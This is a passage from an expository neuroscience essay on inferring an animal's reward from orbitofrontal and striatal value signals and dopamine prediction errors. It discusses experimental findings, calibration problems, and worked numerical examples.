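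Taken at face value, these recordings imply that the pellet's reward hadn't changed and only its predicted value had fallen. The pellet would then have been better than predicted, and the positive errors would have raised the sound's value again, as the researchers observed. Yet in a separate test, rats pressed a lever less often for the same pellets after a meal. The reward that trains the rat's predictions may therefore differ from the one that determines how hard it works, or the dopamine response to food may not be a pure prediction error. These recordings also conflict with those of Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose rats showed no clear response to an unexpected pellet after filling up on pellets. Their rats had a second reward available, which may explain the difference.

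Measuring the state of the body isn't always enough either. Keramati and Gutkin discuss experiments in which animals received water through a tube into the stomach. The water satisfied their thirst as well as drinking did, but they didn't learn to work for it. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain estimates how much an outcome will help from its taste and feel in the mouth. An observer who calculated the reward from the change in the body's water would therefore overestimate the reward from water given through the tube.

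A reward recovered at one level of need may be of little use for predicting the reward at another. Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar water and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then used drugs to mimic a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting the salt again. Perfect recordings from the training sessions would have given the salty water a negative reward, which was correct at the time. To discover that the reward could become positive, an observer would have had to record from a rat that needed salt.

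## Value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex

To use the subtraction on an animal, an observer needs a brain region from which to record value. The best-known candidate is the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Economists proposed in the 18th century that people choose by calculating the subjective value of each option. WashU Medicine describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex in 2006 as the first concrete evidence of such a calculation in the brain.

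The orbitofrontal cortex has connections suited to signalling value. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, note that it is the only prefrontal area with input from all the senses, and that it has strong two-way links with the striatum and the amygdala. Damage to the region changes how animals use value. A monkey that has eaten its fill of one food normally switches to another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that damage to the centre of the region greatly reduces this switching. Damage to the amygdala also affects such choices, but damage to the hippocampus or several other frontal areas does not.

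### Neurons that track the value of juice

*Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reports recordings of 931 neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will take one drop of A over one drop of B, but it will switch if offered enough B. The amount of B at which it picks each juice equally often gives their relative value. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical session in which one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B.

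Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of cell. Offer value cells encode the value of one particular juice, chosen value cells encode the value of whatever the monkey picks, and the third kind encodes which juice it picks, regardless of the amount. For example, when a monkey that values one drop of A as much as 4.1 drops of B chooses one drop of A over three drops of B, the offer value cells for A encode 4.1, those for B encode 3, and the chosen value cells encode 4.1. These three variables explained the recordings better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The activity didn't depend on the side of the screen where a juice appeared or the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes.

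The responses are also nearly linear, as the calibrations require. Rustichini and colleagues examined 447 offer value responses and found that individual responses curved in either direction, but the average curvature was slight. Some cells fire less as value rises, so the observer has to reverse the sign of their responses before combining them with the rest.

### The value of an offer and the value of a state

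A state's value covers all the reward still to come, whatever its source, but an offer value cell tracks only one juice, even when the monkey turns that juice down. Suppose the monkey chooses six drops of B over one drop of A, and fully expects the six drops when they arrive. An observer who uses the cells for A will recover a reward of 4.1 for the six drops. If no A had been on offer, the observer would have recovered a reward of zero for the same six drops.

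Chosen value is closer to the value required for the subtraction, but it leaves out the rewards of later trials. Suppose each trial has two steps. In the first, offers appear and the monkey decides immediately. In the second, the juice arrives and the wait for the next trial begins. The juice is worth 5 on average, γ is 0.9 per step, and the monkey has learned the correct values. The wait is then worth 23.7, because it leads to an endless series of trials. The table shows a trial on which the monkey chooses juice worth 4.1.

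| Step | State value before and after | Chosen value before and after | Prediction error | Real reward | Reward recovered from chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers appear | 23.7, 25.4 | 0, 4.1 | −0.81 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Juice arrives | 25.4, 23.7 | 4.1, 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The recovered reward is correct for the juice because, after discounting, later trials contribute equally to value before and after it arrives. But the observer also finds a penalty of 4.5 every time offers appear, however good they are, and might conclude that monkeys dislike being offered juice. This penalty arises because the monkey already expected an average offer during the wait, but the chosen value signal didn't include that expectation. The false penalty is a shaping term, so it wouldn't change the optimal policy in this task, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what the monkey finds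 rewarding.

In other respects, the monkey signals combine the factors that a state value should. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe experiments in which neurons responded to the amount of juice, its probability, the delay before it and the effort of getting it. In rats, however, the amount of food and the delay affect different groups of cells. An observer who recorded only the cells that respond to amount would miss the discounting for delay.

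Which options dominate the recording may also matter. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) showed two monkeys pairs of pictures associated with different amounts of juice and had them watch one picture for a change in brightness. The neurons mostly encoded the value of the more rewarding picture, even when the monkey was attending to the other one. That signal would be useful in a task where the monkey is about to take the better option. Here the monkeys could not choose between the pictures, so the signal could overstate what they expected to receive.

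### Whether the alternatives change the signal

If a neuron's response to apple juice depended on what else was on offer, the observer would recover a different reward for apple juice each time the alternative changed. In early recordings by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons seemed to behave somewhat like this, encoding only which of two rewards the monkey preferred.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found instead that cells tracking one juice responded the same way whichever juice it was paired with. This property, which they call menu invariance, guarantees consistent choices. In an example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon should also prefer lobster to salmon. A diner who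 chose salmon over lobster would have to value at least one dish differently depending on the alternative. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex make such inconsistent choices more often than other people, according to a study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai argue that the neurons Tremblay and Schultz recorded did carry value, but with a gain that changed with the range of rewards on offer. If so, an observer could recover value from their firing, but would have to correct for the gain before comparing values recorded under different ranges.

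### A gain that changes between blocks

When experimenters widen the range of values on offer, offer value cells respond less steeply. Rustichini and colleagues describe the slope as inversely proportional to the value range, so that the same range of firing rates covers the available values.

Suppose a value signal can rise up to 20 spikes per second above its baseline. In a narrow block of trials, drinks are worth up to 5, so the gain is 4 spikes per second for each unit of value. In a wide block, they are worth up to 10, so the gain falls to 2. The error signal has a gain of 2 in both blocks. An observer who calibrates in the narrow block gets a relative gain, k, of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and may keep using it in the wide block. The table shows what happens to a drink worth 5, with baselines removed and nothing of value to follow. The correct answer is 10 in both blocks, in units of the error signal.

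| Drink worth 5 | Value signal | Error signal | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow block, fully predicted | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wide block, fully predicted | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wide block, half predicted | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Wide block, complete surprise | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the wide block, the recovered reward falls from 10 to 5 as the monkey learns to predict the drink, so checking for drift would reveal the mistake. An observer who had recordings only from trained animals would not see this drift, and combining the two blocks could reverse the order of the rewards. A predicted drink worth 4 in the narrow block has a recovered reward of 0.5 × 16 = 8, while one worth 6 in the wide block has a recovered reward of 0.5 × 12 = 6.

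The cells for each juice adapt to that juice's own range, so the observer may need two conversion factors within a single block. In an example from Rustichini and colleagues, offers of A range up to 2 drops and offers of B range up to 5, so one drop of A produces the same firing rate as 2.5 drops of B. If the range of B doubles, one drop of A matches 5 drops of B. A monkey that compared the two firing rates directly would change its preferences whenever the experimenter changed the range.

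Monkeys don't choose between juices by comparing raw firing rates. In 220 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues doubled or halved the range of one juice partway through. Comparing raw rates should have changed the juices' relative value by a factor of two, but the ratio of relative values between blocks averaged 1.006. Some later stage of the decision must therefore correct for the cells' adaptation to the range. If the prediction error also uses the corrected value, an observer who records the cells has to make the same correction.

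Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the cells adapt only partly, so doubling k when the experimenter doubles the range would overcorrect. If the gain in our example fell from 4 to 3 instead of 2, the right k would be about 0.67. An observer who doubled it to 1 would recover 15 for the predicted drink instead of 10. It would be safer to calibrate k separately in each block, by comparing predicted with surprising juice.

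Even then, the observer should discard the start of the block. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, whereas dopamine neurons adjust their gain within about 2 seconds. Suppose both gains eventually halve when the range doubles. The correct k is 0.5 before the change, drops to 0.25 when only the dopamine neurons have adapted, and returns to 0.5 once the cortex has adapted too. The original calibration then works again, but the units of the error signal have changed, so a drink worth 5 now gives a recovered reward of 5 instead of 10.

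The problem also affects brain scanning. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports evidence of the same adaptation in people choosing between immediate and delayed payments, in areas including the ventral striatum and the prefrontal cortex.

### Reading value from many neurons at once

A decoder is a program that estimates a quantity from the activity of many neurons, which could reduce the effect of noise in individual cells. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) built one for devices that might someday respond to what a user wants. They used 23 recording sessions from two monkeys, with about 28 neurons per session. On each trial the monkey looked at two pictures, each associated with one to five drops of juice, and chose one. They trained a neural network to predict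 the choice from the recordings.

The decoder predicted the monkeys' choices better than chance on trials held out from training, even when the two pictures were worth the same amount of juice. Rouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it detects changes in the monkey's subjective value from trial to trial. When one picture was worth much more, the monkeys almost always chose it, but the decoder's predictions were still far from perfect. Recordings from so few neurons evidently leave out much of what guides the monkeys' choices.

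An imperfect decoder adds noise and also biases its estimates towards the average. Suppose the items are worth one to five drops equally often, and a linear regression explains half the variance in their value. The estimates then shrink halfway towards the average of 3, so the decoder reads a five-drop item as 4 and a one-drop item as 2, on average. If the observer used these readings without correction, a predicted five-drop reward would look twice as large as a predicted one-drop reward instead of five times as large. The observer should therefore treat the decoder's output as another value signal in unknown units, and calibrate it against the error signal. This would remove the bias, but a single reading would still typically be off by about 1.4 drops. Averaging 100 trials would reduce that to about 0.14.

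The calibration wouldn't carry over to another day, because Rouse and colleagues recorded different cells in each session and trained a new decoder every time. The observer also has to allow for a delay when pairing the signal with dopamine responses, since value information appears in the orbitofrontal cortex about 200 milliseconds after the monkey looks at each item in turn.

### A map of the task

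Wilson and colleagues propose that the orbitofrontal cortex represents which state of the task the animal is in, especially when the animal can't tell from what it sees or hears, and that other regions learn the values of those states. They doubt that representing value is the orbitofrontal cortex's main function.

Their theory explains why damage to the region affects some tasks and not others. In one experiment, monkeys had to alternate between two options, with five seconds between choices. Healthy monkeys reached about 90 percent correct, but monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. In another experiment, without the delay, monkeys with this damage could learn to alternate. They could evidently still learn which choices were rewarded, but not when the right choice depended on remembering the previous one.

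The neurons also change what they respond to when the task changes. When an odour's identity predicted reward, about 77 percent of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex distinguished between odours. When reward depended instead on whether an odour matched the previous one, only 15 percent did, while 63 percent distinguished matches from mismatches. The finding extends to people. In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues decoded hidden states of a 16-state task from brain scans of this region.

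Neural activity that encodes states can easily look like a value signal. Each state has a value, so an observer can train a decoder to map the activity pattern for each state to its value. Suppose the decoder learns to output 10 for a state in which the animal receives a drink, and the experimenter then replaces the drink with one worth 5. Once the animal has adjusted, its prediction errors return to 0, but the state's pattern may not have changed. In that case the decoder still outputs 10, and the observer recovers the reward of the old drink.

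Some evidence favours value over this kind of fixed label. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. But fullness could be part of the state, and Wilson and colleagues count responses to fullness among the findings that don't fit a pure value signal.

The orbitofrontal cortex may carry both value and the structure of the task. Zhou, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Rat orbitofrontal ensemble activity contains multiplexed but dissociable representations*, found that groups of neurons in rats carried both, and that the two could be separated. They suggest that the value and task-structure theories of the region may describe opposite ends of a continuum. In monkeys, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable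 representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, likewise separated value from choice and expected outcome in population activity. If value is generally separable, an observer could extract it without settling what the region is for. A signal for the task state would also be useful when the errors and values come from different sessions, because it could show which state the animal believes it is in.

### Whether dopamine neurons use these values

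The value recorded for the subtraction should be the one that enters the prediction error. Wilson and colleagues discuss a directly relevant experiment, in which rats collected juice from two wells. Every 60 trials, the experimenters changed how soon each well delivered juice or how much it delivered. Some of the rats had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of the brain, which left their behaviour normal. The experimenters recorded dopamine neurons on the damaged side and compared 50 of them with 30 from undamaged rats.

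In undamaged rats, the response to a newly introduced reward shrank over the block as the rats came to expect it. If the orbitofrontal cortex supplied the expected values, rats with damage there would have nothing to subtract from the reward, so their response should not have shrunk. It did not shrink when the short and long delays were swapped between the wells, but it did when one well began to give more reward than before.

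Wilson and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that the damaged side can't keep track of which well the rat is at, so it learns the average value of the two. Swapping the delays leaves that average unchanged, so there is nothing to learn, whereas a larger reward raises the average. Dopamine neurons on the damaged side still responded to odours that predicted reward, which they shouldn't do if that side had no values.

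The theory predicted no change in the damaged rats' response when a small reward replaced a large one, but the response shrank. The experimenters had sometimes added a third drop to the large reward when a rat seemed to be losing interest, and the model fits once it includes that drop. This adjustment is reasonable, but Wilson and colleagues made it after seeing the data. They predict that the response would not shrink without the extra drop.

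*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. In the task, a rat chose one of two ports, and its choice made one of two further ports likely to open. The rat then had to enter whichever port opened. One of these further ports gave water with a probability of 80 percent and the other with a probability of 20 percent, and the probabilities swapped at unpredictable times. This design distinguishes between the values a rat compares when it chooses and the value it learns about when the outcome arrives.

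Researchers recorded 477 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster, in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. As the rats entered the outcome port, the firing of 36 percent of the units varied with the port's expected value. At most 7 percent varied with the difference in value between the choices, and 13 percent with the value of the chosen port. Silencing the region at the outcome did not change how much that trial's reward affected the next choice, but it weakened the influence of the previous two trials. In the researchers' model of the task, weakening the expected value that the rat compares with the reward produces the same pattern, because that value summarises earlier outcomes.

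The expected value that the animal compares with the reward is very close to what the subtraction needs, and the recording captures it at the right moment, just before learning updates it. But at its peak, this value explained less than 1 percent of the remaining variance in the population's activity, so reading it would take many neurons and trials. The recordings also can't rule out a state code, because the two ports always swap together, which makes expected value a rescaled belief about the hidden state. For example, a rat that is 90 percent sure the open port is the good one should expect water with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

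Miller and colleagues also calculated expected values from the rats' past rewards, counting water as 1 and no water as 0. This is a sensible way to find neurons that carry value, but it assumes the reward that an observer would want to recover. Because the experiment used only one size of water drop, it couldn't show whether the signal would scale correctly with better or worse rewards.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without changing the value of each offer, which implies a role in choice. Miller and colleagues suggest that the species or the type of task could explain why these results differ from those in rats. A role in choice wouldn't rule out a role in learning, since the brain could use the same value for both, but it also wouldn't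 show that dopamine neurons receive the signal.

The monkey recordings contain a nearly linear signal that an observer could calibrate within a block, but it covers only the current trial. The rat recordings contain a value that seems to take part in learning, but the signal is faint and covers only a single reward. Neither set of recordings shows that this value is the one in the dopamine signal. Stimulating these neurons while recording dopamine, as Campbell and colleagues did for the striatum, would test that directly. In Wilson and colleagues' model, the orbitofrontal cortex instead supplies the current state, and the ventral striatum stores that state's value and passes it to the dopamine neurons.

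## Value and error signals in the striatum and dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons send most of their output to the striatum, where dopamine changes the strength of connections from the cortex. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the values it corrects may well be in the striatum, and an observer could record both signals from one circuit.

### Cells that track the value of an action

Samejima, Ueda and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, trained two monkeys to turn a handle left or right for a large or small drink of water. In one block of trials, the chance of the large drink was 90 percent for turning left and 50 percent for turning right. In another, it was 50 percent for left and 10 percent for right. The monkeys came to prefer left about equally in both blocks, so a neuron that fired more in the first was tracking the value of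 turning left rather than the choice itself.

The researchers recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that were active enough. During the second before the monkey moved, 43 of these tracked the value of one action but not the other, and showed no link to the movement. Only one neuron tracked value regardless of the action.

The subtraction requires the value of the state, which these cells don't directly represent. In the maze from earlier sections, the start box has action values of 4 for turning left and 9 for turning right. Its state value is 9 if the rat always turns right. An observer who had recorded both action values could calculate the state value by weighting each one by how often the rat chooses that action and adding the results.

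### The objection from slow drift

A neuron's firing often drifts over a recording session. Action values also change slowly, because animals take many trials to learn. Two slowly changing signals can easily correlate by chance, and the usual statistical tests then give false positives because they assume independent trials.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing wandered at random, and a standard test classified 42 percent of them as action-value cells. The test classified the same share of simulated neurons that did carry action values. They then compared recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from a simulated task unrelated to either experiment. The test still classified 36 percent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 percent of the auditory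 cortex neurons as action-value cells. Adding more trials did not solve the problem.

A drifting neuron's activity hardly changes within a trial, so its drop across any one transition is close to 0. An observer who mistakes this activity for a value signal will therefore add almost nothing to the prediction error and take the error itself to be the reward.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test of whether a neuron's activity follows the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. They applied it to earlier recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, a neighbouring region. The share of apparent action-value responses fell from 32 percent to 3.6 percent. In simulations, the test detected 29 percent of true action-value neurons, so reduced sensitivity alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

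They also objected that a neuron might encode the probability of choosing left, which an animal can learn without calculating any values. In their simulations, 38 percent of such neurons were classified as action-value neurons. Mistaking choice probability for value would defeat the purpose of recording value, because the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between action values, which shaping leaves unchanged.

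Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalyzing their own recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. They argued that comparing sessions can be too strict a test. Their sessions all had similar blocks, so action values were often similar across sessions, and a real action-value cell could fail. They therefore added tests that scrambled each neuron's firing but preserved its slow fluctuations. Action-value signals remained significant in these tests in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Even in the comparison between sessions, signals were significant in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

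Shin and colleagues also looked at monkeys that chose between immediate and delayed juice. The values in that task changed randomly from trial to trial, so slow drift could not be mistaken for a value signal, and the striatal neurons still carried value. This is good evidence that drift does not explain all striatal value signals, although it doesn't validate the recordings that had failed the test.

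The second objection was partly right. Many of the rat neurons mixed action values with their difference or their sum. The sum, which Shin and colleagues treat as a rough stand-in for the value of the state, was more prominent in the ventral striatum than in the dorsal striatum. But the sum can change when the state value does not. If the value of the crumb in the maze rises from 4 to 8, the sum rises from 13 to 17, while the state value stays at 9 for a rat that always turns right.

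When the rats learned whether they had won water, neurons in all eight areas, including the dorsolateral striatum, encoded the value of the action just chosen. This signal is more useful because it is close to the value the prediction error should use and is present at the right time.

### What dopamine neurons subtract

The formula for the prediction error subtracts the current value from what follows. A neuron could instead divide the reward by the expectation, which would also make responses to expected rewards smaller. If two unexpected drinks produce responses of 4 and 10, subtracting an expectation of 3 leaves 1 and 7, whereas dividing by 2 leaves 2 and 5. Adding the expectation back recovers the original responses only if the neuron subtracts.

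Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, tested this by giving mice water drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. On about half the trials the water came without warning. On most of the others an odour told the mouse when the water would come, but not how much. The odour lowered the dopamine response by about the same amount for every drop size, which fits subtraction rather than division. The pattern held in 35 of 40 neurons.

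The response to unexpected water levelled off for large drops. The odour lowered the response by the same amount for every drop size, so the levelling-off seems to happen before the expectation is subtracted. Adding the expectation back would therefore recover the response to unexpected water, not the volume of water.

Eshel and colleagues also found one source of the expectation. In the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain where they recorded, neurons next to the dopamine neurons release the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and their firing reflects how much reward the animal expects. When the researchers stimulated these GABA neurons with light, the dopamine response to water fell by a constant amount, just as it did after the odour. Silencing them partly restored the response to expected water. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* adds that the arrival or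 absence of a reward has little effect on these neurons, so their firing appears to reflect mainly the expected reward, not the reward received.

In *Distributed and mixed information in monosynaptic inputs to dopamine neurons*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons, in seven areas of the mouse brain. Information about actual and predicted reward was spread across these areas, and many single neurons carried a combination of the two. Some of the inputs therefore already resembled partial prediction errors.

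Because the inputs are mixed, an observer can't avoid the subtraction by recording an input that carries only reward. The observer would have to separate reward from expectation before reading either. It is also risky to treat an input as a value signal just because it responds to a cue, since it may also carry part of the reward or error signal.

### A circuit that takes differences

Campbell and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how a value signal enters the dopamine response. To study dopamine learning without the other effects of a natural reward, they replaced the reward with dopamine itself. Mice smelled one of two odours. One was paired with stimulation. On 75 percent of trials with that odour, light from an optical fibre stimulated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. Nothing followed the other odour. The researchers adjusted the light to release about as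 much dopamine as an 8-microlitre drop of water.

Over days of training, the dopamine signal came to look like a prediction error. It rose after the first odour, dipped when the stimulation did not arrive, and responded less to stimulation that the odour had predicted. Control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these effects. But the learned responses to the odour and to missing stimulation were small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water.

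The researchers then looked for the value that had produced these responses. Most neurons in the striatum belong to one of two types, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Only the D1 neurons came to respond more to the odour that predicted stimulation, and they showed no direct response to the dopamine. A prediction of reward should likewise grow with training without responding to the reward itself.

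*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports a related experiment in which mice made choices. Researchers recorded 5,109 striatal units in eight mice and found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create signals for the value of individual actions. Together, the two experiments suggest that dopamine helps build value signals in the striatum.

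Campbell and colleagues tested whether D1 neurons also drive dopamine release by stimulating them with seven patterns of light in mice that had not learned the odour task. The D1 neurons' activity closely followed the patterns, while dopamine release followed changes in the patterns.

| Pattern of D1 stimulation | Dopamine release |
|---|---|
| Steady pulses at 20 per second, for 1 or 2 seconds | Rises at the start and dips at the end |
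| Steady pulses at 5, 10 or 20 per second, for 3 seconds | The same, with larger responses at higher rates, and settles below baseline in between |
| Ramp from 0 up to 40 per second | Rises a little during the ramp, then dips sharply when it stops |
| Ramp from 40 down to 0 per second | Rises sharply at the start, then stays low |

The researchers described the link between D1 firing and dopamine as a filter, a rule that weights recent input and adds it up. In the best filter, D1 firing first raises dopamine and then, after a short delay, lowers it, so the output is roughly the current input minus the input a moment earlier. The researchers fitted the filter to six of the patterns and used it to predict dopamine release for the seventh. Across all such tests, it explained 81 percent of the variance in dopamine release and 69 percent of the variance in the firing of individual dopamine neurons.

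The filter's shape also reflects the discount factor. If its two phases were equal in area, a steady input would eventually produce no response, and γ would be 1. In the recordings, the negative phase was larger, so a steady input held dopamine slightly below baseline, as the (ln γ)V term in the continuous formula requires. A filter with γ fixed at 1 predicted the data less well.

The estimate of 0.53 per second mentioned earlier comes from 55 dopamine neurons and means that the input would have to grow by about 89 percent per second to leave dopamine unchanged. Masset and colleagues' estimate of 0.56, from mice waiting through delays of different lengths, implies growth of 79 percent. Sousa and colleagues' estimate of about 0.9 implies only 11 percent. The first two estimates are close even though they come from very different methods, but the third implies a much more patient animal.

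Finally, the researchers used a drug to silence the lateral nucleus accumbens in mice that had learned to expect real water after an odour. Dopamine neurons responded much more to predicted water and less to the odour, while their response to unpredicted water didn't change. That is what should happen if the region supplies part of the expectation. The neurons' responses to unfamiliar odours also stayed the same, so the drug had not simply dulled the response to smells.

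### Using the filter to recover reward

These results suggest a practical version of the subtraction. An observer would first find the filter by stimulating D1 neurons when there is no reward. The observer would then record D1 firing and dopamine during a natural task, pass the D1 recording through the filter, and subtract the result from the dopamine signal to estimate the reward. When expected water arrives, for example, the value signal falls and the filter predicts a dip in dopamine. If dopamine does not dip, the reward must have cancelled the predicted dip.

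The filter would handle much of the calibration. It converts D1 firing into units of dopamine and applies the learner's discount factor at the same time, so the observer wouldn't need to know the conversion factor or the discount factor separately. Campbell and colleagues did not perform this subtraction. They aimed to explain how the circuit computes the error, and they fitted the filter under conditions where the reward was zero.

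Their odour experiment would be a good first test, because the experimenter knows exactly when the artificial reward arrives. The remainder should contain a burst when the light comes on, and nothing when the odour appears or the stimulation fails to arrive. But the existing recordings aren't compatible enough for this test. The researchers fitted the filter to D1 spikes, but measured D1 responses to the odours as the brightness of a calcium indicator. They also measured those responses and dopamine in different mice.

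The filter's accuracy is also a concern. The stimulation experiments contained no reward, so a perfect filter would have left a remainder of zero. The actual filter left 19 percent of the variance in dopamine release unexplained, so the standard deviation of the remainder was about 44 percent of the dopamine signal's. An observer would have interpreted all of this remainder as reward or punishment. The learned responses in the odour task were so small that errors of this kind could easily hide them.

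Artificial stimulation also may not reveal the filter that applies under natural conditions. Light makes many D1 neurons fire together, whereas different cells naturally fire at different moments. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that some D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens excite dopamine neurons overall and others inhibit them, depending on where they send their output. A single filter would then work only for the mixture of cells that the light activated.

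Even an accurate filter covers only one source of value. *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error* (Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida, 2017) describes dopamine neurons as computing the error from many partly redundant inputs. Any value that reaches these neurons by another route will appear in the recovered reward as a shaping term. But an observer who records more inputs could count the same value twice. Campbell and colleagues suggest that D1 neurons may affect dopamine partly through inhibitory circuits in the ventral tegmental area. If the GABA neurons that Eshel and colleagues studied belong to this pathway, adding their signal to the filtered D1 signal would cause this double counting.

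### Many dopamine neurons and many errors

So far we have treated dopamine as one error signal, which would be a fair description in the simplest case. Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, found that dopamine neurons in one part of the mouse midbrain followed the same response pattern but differed in how strongly they responded (their gain). An observer could divide each neuron's response by its gain and average the results to reduce noise.

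Campbell and colleagues discuss evidence that each dopamine neuron has its own discount factor, which stays the same across tasks. A mixture of such neurons could explain why no single γ fitted both short and long delays in the monkeys described earlier. Recovering reward would then require pairing each neuron's error with a value computed at the same γ.

In the earlier chain A → B → C → end, with a reward of 10 on the last step, a channel with a γ of 0.9 has values of 8.1, 9 and 10 at A, B and C, and a channel with a γ of 0.5 has values of 2.5, 5 and 10. Both have errors of 0, and either one gives the correct rewards. If an observer averages the channels first, the values become 5.3, 7 and 10 and the discount factor becomes 0.7. The reward for moving from A to B is then calculated as 5.3 − 0.7 × 7 = 0.4, although the animal received nothing for that move.

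However, the two channels can reveal more about the reward than one channel can if they are kept separate. A single set of errors leaves the shaping potential undetermined, but a reward that must fit two sets with different discount factors is much more constrained. In the maze, for example, suppose a trained rat usually turns right and occasionally turns left, both channels receive the same reward, and the end of the trial has value 0 in both.

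| Event | Error at γ = 0.9 | Error at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left and gets the crumb | −5 | −1 |
| Enters the corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Gets the pellet | 0 | 0 |

The errors for the pellet are equal, so the corridor must have the same value, x, in both channels. The errors for the crumb differ by 4, so the start box's value must be 4 higher in the first channel than in the second. Entering the corridor produced no error in either channel, so these values must also differ by 0.9x − 0.5x. Setting 0.4x equal to 4 gives x = 10, which is the reward for the pellet.

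The observer has found this reward without recording any values. The crumb must also be worth 4 more than entering the corridor, and if the corridor entrance is known to give no reward, the crumb is worth exactly 4. This result for prediction errors parallels Cao and colleagues' result that an observer can use two agents with different discount factors to identify a reward that would be ambiguous from one agent alone.

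The method relies on the occasional left turn and would reveal nothing on a fixed chain with no choices. The observer must know both discount factors and put the two channels in the same units. Noise is also a problem because the calculation divides by the difference between the discount factors. If they were 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, the same recording error would make the error in x four times as large.

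Dopamine neurons may also differ in how they weigh good and bad surprises. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that some respond more strongly to better-than-expected outcomes and others to worse-than-expected ones. If each neuron learns its own prediction, the first group will settle on optimistic values and the second on pessimistic ones. Together they could represent the whole range of likely rewards, not just the average.

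Suppose an animal gets a drink worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. An optimistic neuron that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones converges to a value of 7.5, and a pessimistic neuron with the opposite weights converges to 2.5. When the drink arrives, their errors are 2.5 and 7.5. Adding each neuron's error to its value gives 10, the reward, in both cases.

An observer who ignores the differences between the neurons recovers the wrong rewards. With weights of 3 and 1, both neurons respond with 7.5 when the drink arrives and −7.5 when it doesn't. If the observer calibrates with a completely unexpected drink, the responses are 30 and 10, an average of 20, or 2 for each unit of reward. With this gain and the average value of 5, the observer calculates a reward of 7.5 ÷ 2 + 5 = 8.75 for the drink and −7.5 ÷ 2 + 5 = 1.25 for no drink, when the true rewards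 are 10 and 0.

Pairing each error with its value may be difficult. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum form an anatomically distinct subclass* reports only a loose match between where dopamine neurons send their output and where their input comes from. If the match were exact, so that each neuron received its predictions from the area it trains, an observer could pair errors with values by following the connections.

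Values may also be spread across cell types. Lowet and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, found that D1 neurons mainly represent the upper end of the range of possible rewards and D2 neurons the lower end. In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, only the activity of D1 neurons looked like value. An observer who recorded only D1 neurons for that reason might overestimate values when rewards are uncertain.

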